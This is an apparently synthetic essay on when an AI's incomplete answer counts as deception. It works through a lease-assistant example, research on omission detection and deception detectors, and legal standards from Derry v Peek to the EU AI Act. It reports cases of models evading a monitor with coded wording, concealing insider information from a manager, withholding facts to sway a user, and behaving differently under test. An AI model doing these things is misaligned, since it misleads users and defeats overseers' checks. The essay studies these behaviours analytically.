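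*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku that included legal contracts. It says there is still much room for improvement on the task. Stray spaces inside words, which scanning software often produces, made these models worse at finding missing lines, and a moderate number of them did more damage than a space between every letter. A tenant who uploads a scanned lease may therefore get a less reliable check than one who uploads clean text. All these models are older than the current ones, which may do better.

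Checking an answer against its source is harder than comparing two copies, because the wording differs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes that summarise medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, one sound and the other either missing a fact from the consultation or containing an added or altered one. A language model then scored each note against the transcript. Across eight judging setups, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs with an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63% of pairs with an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

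Rewording the prompt or asking several times barely helped. It did help to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught both about equally often, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

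These results weaken the argument that a model is being deceptive when it omits information it was given. Suppose a developer's records show that the model received all twelve grounds but listed nine. The records prove that the text was in the context window, but the model may still have failed to detect that its list was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' test for concealment, which depends on whether the model already had the information, could therefore count some oversights as concealment.

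### Pages the model never received

The models in those tests had the complete text to compare with, but in version 2 the model has only the trimmed pages. Unless those pages contain a sign of the gap, such as a clause on page 3 that refers to "ground 11", only the trimming software can report that the text is incomplete.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take account of how complete their evidence is. In one example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles shown contains it. The right answer is no if the titles are the official index of the whole conference, but if they are only the top twenty results of a keyword search, the right answer is that there is no way to tell. The researchers built 2,500 such pairs, keeping the question and the facts the same within each pair and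 changing only the coverage of the evidence.

They tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a plain prompt, these gave an unjustified "no" in 37%, 76% and 41% of the cases where the evidence was insufficient. The models did much better when the input stated outright whether the list was complete and the prompt explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then answered correctly for both lists in 95 to 100% of the pairs that contrasted a complete list with a partial one. With the same prompt, they did so in 6 to 15% of pairs when only the type of source implied whether the list was complete.

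For the lease example, this suggests the trimming software should add a plain sentence to the input, such as "this is an extract, and pages 40 to 52 are missing". Leaving the model to infer the gap from a label like "search results" would probably fail much more often, at least with small models.

### When the tenant asks "is that all?"

Suppose the tenant reads the nine grounds and asks, "Is that all?" In version 1, the model can now write the three grounds it never reached. In version 2, it still has only the trimmed pages, so it can properly say only that these are all the grounds in the text it received. In version 3, it can search for recent changes or mention its cutoff date.

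In every version, a plain "yes" would turn the omission into a false statement, but it still wouldn't show that the model meant to mislead. Min and colleagues had their models write out what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence was enough to answer the question. When an answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence. A model that takes an extract for the whole statute and answers "yes" has made the same kind of error as Steffi, who wrongly told Paul that there was no talk on Friday.

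A gap can also come to light without anyone asking about it. The next day, the tenant pastes the full statute into the same conversation and asks about the deposit. The context window now contains both the model's list of nine grounds and the statute's twelve. This can't make the first answer deceptive, because it can't change why the model wrote it. But the intentional definition also covers *sustaining* a false belief, so staying silent about the missing grounds from then on could be a new deception.

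For the omission to be chosen, the model would have to notice the mismatch, have a chance to mention it, and stay silent in order to keep the tenant's belief in place. The deposit question gives it that chance. It is much less certain that the model noticed the mismatch, because models often overlook missing text. A developer could copy the conversation and ask, in the copy, whether the earlier list was complete. A correct reply would show that the model can find the gap when prompted, but not that it had noticed the gap while writing about deposits.

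People can also learn of a gap. If tenants complain that the assistant's lists stop early, the developer who reads the complaints then knows about the problem, and any later tenant who gets such a list is relying on one that the developer knowingly left incomplete. That developer is now in the same position as the one who skipped the truncation notice to save an afternoon's work. Both are clearly careless, but they are deceiving people only if knowingly allowing a false belief is enough for deception.

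### Why labelled examples are hard to obtain

A program that could reliably detect deception would settle such cases. But to test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has such examples for *strategic* deception, in which a system causes a false belief to achieve some outcome.

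They adapt a classification that Mitchell and Thompson devised for animals in 1986. A stick insect deceives *passively*, since it can't stop looking like a stick. *Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but instinct or training is enough to explain it. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play, because whining has worked before. In *complex* deception, someone acts for the effect on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests its deception is conditioned rather than complex.

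The same doubt arises for AI systems. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording without representing the monitor. The summaries would look the same either way, although the researchers think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task.

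An assistant rewarded in training for signed leases could similarly develop a habit of leaving out alarming grounds. That could satisfy the selected-function test, but the intentional definition requires that the model left them out because of what the tenant would then believe. The lease example stipulates that reason for version 4, but with a real model somebody would have to prove it.

Researchers often produce deceptive behaviour by placing a model in a fictional scenario, which raises the problems of role play and unstable beliefs again. One workaround is to ignore intention and look for statements that the model represents as false. That might catch an unfounded "yes, that's all", but it would miss the original lease answer, in which every statement is true. Another workaround is to rely on the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for current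 models but possibly not for future ones, and Google's accidental penalty shows how training can remove admissions from that reasoning without removing the behaviour.

### Four ways to misread a deceptive-looking answer

Shkolnikov's coin-tossing program, which looks deceptive in a quarter of its runs, is the starting point for a list of four mistaken inferences:

- *Deferred commitment* is treating a model's later report of a choice, or of a reason, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier.
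- *Selection misattribution* is treating an unlucky random pick as the model's preference.
- *Utility misattribution* is treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.
- *Emergence misattribution* is concluding that a model developed a deceptive strategy by itself, when the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

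Shkolnikov tested for each of them with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are open, so the experiments could measure each answer's probability before the software selected one.

In the guessing game, a model saw ten numbered options and was told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and no run contained a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, it named one anyway, and the answers across runs were spread over all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models put about 99.9% of the probability on it, so they can evidently retain a secret choice when there is one.

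A tenant who discovers the missing grounds might ask the model, "Did you leave those out on purpose?" Because the model generates its reply from a conversation that now includes the accusation, either a confession or a denial would be weak evidence of whether it withheld anything.

Another experiment used a twenty-line equipment log and questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The models sometimes gave the false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. The sampling rule often excluded the less likely answer, so the false one was possible in only 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one answer in five was false. An unlucky draw of this kind could also explain a single list that stopped at nine, so it would need to be ruled out before inferring a motive.

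The stock-trading experiments come closest to version 4. They reconstruct a scenario from earlier research in which an AI trader receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. A manager later asks whether the AI had non-public information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip, and kept the profits the same whatever the AI answered. The preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma, and 13 points higher for Qwen, when the manager didn't know about the tip than when she did.

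This is the pattern one would expect if the possibility of misleading Amy helped produce the answer. But the size of the effect varied greatly with the wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when "no" was the concealing answer and 8 points when the question was reversed. For Qwen, it was 25 points and 1 point, respectively.

Other parts of the experiment fit a strategic explanation less well. Telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment, but it still did so somewhat when concealing the tip would forfeit the profits, which a trader pursuing that goal should avoid. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood which answer would cost money. An explicit instruction not to mention the source increased concealment far more than a motive alone, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

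Shkolnikov concludes from this that a model's preferences can depend on whether it can mislead someone, but that no existing experiment shows the deceptive objective to be the model's own. The second point matters less than the first in the tenant's case, because Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. An assistant that withheld grounds because a landlord's agent had told it to get signatures could still count as deceiving. The source of the objective mainly affects who deserves the blame.

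### Reading a model's internal states

Asking a model about its motives adds new text, which changes its state. Reading its internal activity as it writes avoids this problem. As Shkolnikov reports, in 2022 Burns and colleagues used such activity to recover information about whether statements were true. In 2026, Mendozza and Søgaard found internal patterns that respond to truth, and showed that altering a model's activity could change its behaviour. Testing the effect of alterations is important because a pattern that accompanies an answer may play no part in producing it.

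Researchers might use such a method on a model that had received the full statute, looking for a pattern that represents "there are more grounds than these" as the model finished item nine. The absence of that pattern would make an oversight more likely. If the pattern was present, the model had the information in a usable form, which would rule out the simplest kind of oversight but would not show whether the model stopped to mislead the tenant, to save space, or because lists in its training data tended to be short.

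A lie detector trained on false statements may not flag a list of true ones that is incomplete. Cooney, Africa and Irving argued in 2026, according to Shkolnikov, that a proper test of such detectors requires models that researchers have shown to hold information contrary to what they state. The requirement would have to be stricter for the lease answer, because the model would need to have registered that its list was incomplete. Reading a model's internal activity also requires access that outsiders don't have when a company keeps the model private, and it can't reveal anything about pages that never reached the model.

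### Causal tests on the lease example

A *causal test* changes one factor and checks whether the answer changes with it. For the lease example, a developer could make these changes:

| Change | If the answer changes | If it stays the same | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise the length limit** and let the model continue | It adds three grounds, so the limit caused the missing content | The model had finished at nine | Why nobody showed the tenant a notice |
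| **Supply the missing pages** or the new law | It lists twelve, so the missing text caused the gap | The model overlooked the grounds or withheld them | Why the first answer had no warning |
| **State that pages are missing** without supplying them | It adds a warning, so it had lacked a clear sign of the gap | It leaves out warnings even when it has a clear sign | Whether training favoured that silence because it misled people |
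| **Change what the tenant already knows** | The omission depends on the reader's beliefs, or on some cue in the wording | There is no sign that the tenant's beliefs mattered | Whether the model has a fixed habit, and where it came from |

Raising the limit works best if the model continues from the exact text it had produced, because rerunning the whole request could give a different list by chance. A developer who has to start over should repeat both conditions many times. With an open model, the developer can also compare the probability of item ten with that of the marker that ends the answer.

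Supplying the missing pages tests only the effect of the missing content. The third change, stating plainly that pages are missing, is needed to test the effect of the missing notice. If that statement is enough to produce a warning, the model probably gave none earlier because it lacked information. If the model still gives no warning, the developer has found a fault, but Min and colleagues' results with small models show that a model can misjudge incomplete evidence even when it has nothing to gain.

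The last change comes closest to testing intention because, much like Ward and colleagues' definition, it tests whether the system would answer differently if the tenant's belief were already settled. It is useful only if the model received all twelve grounds. The developer could tell the model in one condition that the tenant already has the full list from a lawyer, and in the other that the tenant has no other source. Ordinary helpfulness would lead to shorter answers for the informed tenant, because repeating the list would be pointless. If the model instead gives the informed tenant all twelve grounds and the uninformed tenant nine, the difference is hard to explain as an attempt to help.

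Suppose the model leaves out the last three grounds in 60 of 100 answers to uninformed tenants and in 15 of 100 answers to informed ones. The difference is strong evidence that how informed a tenant seems affects what the model leaves out. But it could not show which of the 60 tenants would have received a full list if they had seemed informed, so a test like this can establish a tendency in the system without resolving an individual complaint.

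The model might also be reacting to the word "lawyer", much as the dog reacts to the door. To test this, the developer could convey the tenant's knowledge in other ways, such as having the tenant quote the ground about redevelopment, or could reverse "yes" and "no" in the question. If the pattern held across many such variations, a simple trained reflex would be a less plausible explanation. The developer could also remove the motive by making the user a student with no lease to sign, but would first need to confirm that the model detects this difference, since the equivalent check failed in the stock-trading experiment.

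Finding no difference between readers would not completely rule out deception, because training could have given the model a habit of omitting alarming grounds whoever the reader is, even if the reader already knows them. In that case, there would be no evidence of deception under the intentional definition, but applying the selected-function test would require the training records.

The tenant can do very little of this alone. They can repeat the question or paste in the statute, but they usually can't see the stop flag, the developer's instructions or the passages the software selected. If the provider has since replaced the model, the tenant may not even be able to reproduce the original answer. A tenant who suspects version 4 therefore needs records from the company they are accusing.

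## How the law and ordinary speakers treat misleading omissions

A single legal system can apply three different standards to an omission that misleads a tenant, depending on the kind of claim. To prove deceit, the tenant must show what somebody knew or believed. To prove negligent misrepresentation, the tenant need only show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Consumer law often requires only that the omission was likely to mislead people.

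### Deceit and the missing condition

The leading English case on deceit was about an omission. In 1882 Parliament allowed a tramway company in Plymouth to run its carriages by steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The directors told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to use steam, but left out the condition. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, and the Board then refused consent for most of the line. The company failed, and Peek sued five directors.

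The Court of Appeal found the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for what they said, whether or not they believed it. The House of Lords in *Derry v Peek* (1889), then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker:

1. knows that it is false;
2. does not believe that it is true; or
3. makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true.

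An honest belief is a defence to deceit, however carelessly the speaker formed it. LawTeacher's study note *Derry v Peek*, updated in March 2026, describes the case as still the foundational authority on deceit in English law.

Derry had known that the Board's consent was necessary, but testified that he did not think of it when the prospectus went out. Lord Bramwell remarked that someone may know a fact and yet not have it "present to his mind at the moment of speaking". A model may be in a similar position if it has the redevelopment ground in its context window but lists only the other nine.

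Bramwell also noticed that the directors could have done just as well by telling investors the truth, that they needed consent and were confident of getting it. Ward and colleagues' test for intention uses similar reasoning. Under that test, if the directors could have sold the shares without investors' false belief, they probably did not intend it. The directors' own barrister accepted that hiding the condition to make "the bait more alluring" would have been fraud.

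The legal test is looser than the intentional definition in that it disregards motive. Herschell held that a person who knowingly makes a false statement commits fraud even without wanting to cheat or injure anyone. A court could therefore find against the developer who knowingly skipped the truncation notice to save an afternoon's work, since that developer did not honestly believe the lists were complete.

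The tenant would first have to persuade the court that the list was a false statement, since all nine grounds are correct. The judges in 1889 disagreed on a similar point. Lord Bramwell thought the prospectus untrue because a conditional right is not an absolute one, while Lord FitzGerald thought it true in a popular or business sense. The tenant has a good argument because the list implied that it was complete.

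Courts have the same trouble finding out what people believed as developers have with models. Herschell asked whether a reasonable person in the directors' position could have believed what they said they believed, and treated the lack of a reasonable basis as possible evidence that they didn't really believe it. He still warned against "blurring the distinction between carelessness and fraud", which is the fourth view's objection to the effect-based definition. He saw a good case for making carelessness in a prospectus a legal wrong too, but thought Parliament should do it.

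### Air Canada's chatbot

In many countries, carelessness can now support a legal claim of its own. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Two words in the reply linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for more than $1,600, applied within the 90 days, and was refused.

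The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What it told Moffatt was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It had been negligent in saying so.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- That reliance caused a loss.

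Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also held that the link to the correct page was no defence, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

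Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal decided the case without finding why the chatbot gave that answer. For a tenant with no access to the company's records, this kind of claim is therefore much easier to prove than deceit.

Moffatt received wrong information and the tenant received only incomplete information, but the second condition covers misleading statements as well as untrue ones. The tenant would have more difficulty proving negligence and reasonable reliance. Negligence depends on whether the company could have avoided the omission. On reliance, Moffatt asked an airline about its own policy, much as a tenant might ask a landlord's chatbot about the lease. A tenant who asked a general-purpose assistant, which warns users to check important answers, would find it harder to show that relying on the list was reasonable.

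### Consumer law and the likely effect

American consumer law uses the word "deceptive" without requiring anyone to intend anything. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the Federal Trade Commission (1983), the consumer protection agency usually called the FTC, gave three conditions for a deceptive practice:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
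2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about a product.

An omission can be legally deceptive before it has misled anyone, and it is enough that it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. This standard is close to Tarsney's definition of deception by AI.

The FTC's definition of deception is narrower than Chisholm and Feehan's. Under it, an omission is misleading only if the missing information was needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from being misleading. In one earlier case, the agency held that a dealer who sells a late-model used car near its list price must disclose a previous use that could have reduced its value, because buyers will assume there was none. In another, it dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in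 Alaska, because nobody had shown that buyers took them for the handmade work of Alaska Natives. The lease answer is more like the used-car case, because the tenant expects a complete list.

The FTC warns that fine print and routine disclaimers can fail to correct a misleading impression. By that reasoning, a permanent line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes would protect a company less than a notice on the truncated answer itself.

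A seller's knowledge can make a deception case easier to prove, though it is not part of the definition of deception. The FTC presumes that omitted information is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need it to evaluate the product.

The third condition also depends on which product the omission concerns. If a landlord's chatbot gives the list, the product is the lease, and the three missing grounds are plainly material to it. If the tenant pays for a general-purpose assistant, the product is the assistant. The more relevant omission may be the company's failure to tell customers that the assistant often reads only extracts of their documents, since that affects how much they will rely on it.

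Similarly, under Article 7 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, headed *Misleading omissions*, a commercial practice is misleading if it omits material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision and the omission is likely to change that decision. The article does not mention intention. According to the British government's guidance *Unfair commercial practices*, UK law is stricter about an *invitation to purchase*, which is roughly an offer that describes a product and gives its price. Omitting material information from one is unlawful even if the omission is unlikely to affect anyone's decision.

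### Whether a length limit excuses an omission

Under Article 7, if a medium limits space or time, a court must consider that limit and anything the trader did to provide the information in another way. For example, a company advertising by text message cannot fit in all its terms but can include a link to them.

The article's allowance is for limits that the medium imposes, and a chat window can easily display twelve grounds. The developer chose the length limit that truncates the assistant's answer, to save money or time. A company that claimed the allowance because its assistant ran out of room would therefore have a weak excuse, much like a shop that printed its terms on a very small card to save paper.

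A company could defend a voice assistant's omission more easily, because reading out twelve grounds with their exceptions could take several minutes and few people would listen to the end. Even so, the court would consider what the company did to make up for the limit, and the assistant could have offered to send the full list to the tenant's phone. Lack of space may sometimes justify leaving out content, but rarely a one-sentence notice.

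The allowance doesn't fit the other causes of omission well. A context window limits what the model can take in, not what the company can tell the customer. A knowledge gap isn't a limit of space, and it isn't a limit of time either, because "time" in this article means the length of a broadcast or a call, not the date when the training data ended. These rules could change, as the European Commission is reviewing the directive as part of its current work on digital fairness in consumer law.

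### The EU's ban on deceptive techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

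According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban can apply even if no human intended the deception. A system may learn deceptive techniques, for instance through reinforcement learning, simply because they improve its performance at the task it was built for. This reasoning is very close to the selected-function test. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that learns to recognise when people are testing it, suspends its unwanted behaviour, and resumes once the test is over. The objective may belong to the provider, the company using the system, or the system itself.

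The guidelines treat accidents differently. A system that *incidentally* presents false or misleading information may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has:

- told users about the system's limitations;
- built in safeguards to keep such errors to a minimum; and
- not intended the system for sensitive contexts such as health or education, where serious harm is likely, and nobody has deployed it there.

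The Commission does not require intention, but it still tries to meet the error condition. Its method is odd as a definition, because warning users cannot change whether a system's behaviour is a technique or an accident. It makes more sense as a rule about when to hold a provider responsible, and in that respect it borrows from the fourth view.

Versions 1 to 3 of the lease example look incidental in this sense, though the missing notice in version 2 might count as a deceptive technique if training had favoured silence because it misled raters. Version 4 would count as one even if nobody at the company wanted the assistant to withhold anything. It would not matter that all nine grounds were correct, since the European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

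Even version 4 might not break the law, because the harm must be significant. The guidelines suggest considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For a tenant, losing a home might meet that standard, but having to move a month early probably would not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban's combined conditions set a high threshold. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

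### Whose knowledge counts

Information about a gap can be in the model, the application or the minds of the company's staff. The table gives the likely outcome of a legal claim in each case, assuming that a court finds the list was presented as complete and that the missing grounds mattered to the tenant's decision.

| Where the information was | Deceit | Negligent misrepresentation | Consumer law |
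|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** had all twelve grounds, and no person knew that it withheld three | Unlikely | Only if reasonable testing would have exposed the habit | Likely |
| **The application** received a stop flag and hid it, and no person looked | Unlikely, unless somebody avoided looking | Likely | Likely |
| **The company's staff** knew that lists often stopped early and said nothing | Possible | Likely | Likely |
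| **Nowhere** | No | No | Possible |

In the first row, a philosopher who believes that models have intentions could say that the model deceived the tenant. A claim for deceit would still probably fail, because it requires a person who lacked an honest belief, and *Moffatt* treated a chatbot as part of a website, which has no beliefs. Nobody may therefore be liable for deceit in the case that most resembles deliberate deception by a machine.

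The second row depends on a distinction that Herschell took from an earlier judge, Lord Blackburn, between knowledge and the means of knowledge. If the program discards a stop flag, or writes it to a log nobody reads, the company has only the means of knowledge. But Herschell added that a person who shuts their eyes to the facts, or purposely avoids inquiring, is just as fraudulent as one who knowingly states a falsehood. A manager who told engineers to stop recording truncated answers, so that nobody could later accuse the company of knowing about them, would be taking a serious risk.

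The third row covers omissions that the model never chose but that people know about and tolerate. A shop's faulty scale cannot cheat anybody, and a shopkeeper who has not noticed the fault is at worst careless. If the shopkeeper learns that the scale overcharges and keeps using it, customers have good reason to say that they are being cheated, even though the scale has not changed. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. If the airline had then left the answer in place, the next customer would have relied on words that the airline knew were misleading.

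A company can also come to want an omission that began by accident. Suppose it tests two versions of its assistant and finds that tenants who see a notice about missing pages are less likely to sign a lease. If it drops the notice for that reason, it intends those tenants to believe the list is complete. The missing content is still accidental, because the software trims documents as before, but the company has left out the notice deliberately. On the intentional definition, the company deceives the tenants, even though the model it uses has no intention to deceive.

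Knowledge inside a company is often divided. Support staff may read the complaints while the marketing department advertises complete answers without ever seeing them. In *Derry v Peek*, Herschell considered each director's evidence separately and found that fraud had not been proved against any of them. If courts look for one person who both knew the truth and was responsible for the statement, a company whose departments rarely talk to each other is better protected against a claim for deceit. Evans and colleagues' proposal would remove that advantage, since it treats a system as having information that its developer should have given it. Consumer law also removes it, because liability does not depend on who knew the truth.

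### How ordinary people judge machines

Definitions of deception often rely on claims about what people would naturally say, and a few experiments have tested such claims with members of the public. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. Participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is not in the hotel, although he thinks she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. Some participants were told that Ken was human, and others that he was a robot that could make its own decisions. In half the stories the manager had in fact just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

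When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said this of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three-quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human. Nearly everyone agreed that Ken had actually deceived the guest when the statement was false, but fewer than one in five did when it was true. This supports the traditional view that deceiving, unlike lying, requires success.

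The participants were evidently willing to say that a machine intended to deceive. But the story described what the robot knew and thought, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a real chatbot whose motives are unknown. Ken also believed his statement was false in every version, so the results cannot show whether people would call an honest mistake deception.

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, came closer to omissions. Each of their 498 participants read one of three stories and judged whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive:

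| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon | 55% | 62 | 23 |
| Recorded video of a guest, without the guest's knowledge, while cleaning a holiday rental | 73% | 78 | −75 |
| Complained to a colleague that it would be sore tomorrow, though it could not feel anything | 55% | 60 | −39 |

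Like the assistant in the lease example, the cleaning robot said nothing false, but participants rated it the most deceptive of the three. They read nothing about why the robot was recording or whether anyone wanted to keep this from the guest. Many of them probably assumed that a person was hiding the recording on purpose, because when Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read this story named the owner or manager of the property. The rating is therefore weak evidence that people call an omission deceptive without needing an intention behind it.

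The comparison has other weaknesses. Secret filming in someone's lodgings invades their privacy, and participants may have rated it more deceptive because they found it more offensive. Only about 60% of them explicitly identified the recording as the behaviour they had been judging. Also, only 55% called a plain falsehood told to a woman with Alzheimer's "deceptive". Most people in that group approved of sparing her feelings, or at least gave reasons for it, which suggests that approval makes people reluctant to use the word. This reluctance would follow if, as van Fraassen claims, "deceived" implies blame.

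Neither experiment varied whether an omission was intentional. A suitable study would give each participant one version of the lease example, with its history, and ask whether the assistant deceived the tenant. It should also offer the answer "misled the tenant without deceiving them", because people limited to yes or no may answer yes just to indicate that something went wrong. Similar options worked in *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021). Participants could classify remarks as misleading or deceiving instead of lying, but they still called certain insincere questions lies, and they judged merely misleading behaviour differently. A further version could state that the company had read complaints about short lists and done nothing, to see whether people then accuse the assistant, the company or both.

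### What usage can settle

Evidence of this kind could settle some of the disputes between the four views. Mele holds that ordinary English has a sense of "deceive" that requires no intention. If nearly everyone denied that the assistant in version 1 deceived the tenant, that sense would seem to exist mainly in dictionaries. If most people accepted that it did, Mahon's complaint that the dictionary definition is too broad would be much weaker.

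Usage also determines how the public will understand an accusation. If most readers take "deceived" to imply a motive, the headline "Chatbot deceives tenants" would mislead them when the story is about a badly chosen length limit.

But a survey cannot establish why a particular list stopped at nine or which standard lawmakers should adopt, and people who assume a hidden motive may be wrong about the facts. English judges and the FTC give closely related words different meanings because the consequences differ. A finding of deceit marks a person as dishonest and can make them pay for everything that followed from the false statement, and Bramwell feared that too loose a test would leave nobody's reputation safe. The FTC's test is meant to protect consumers, so a regulator applying it can object to a truncated list that isn't marked as incomplete without first deciding that anyone at the company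 was dishonest.
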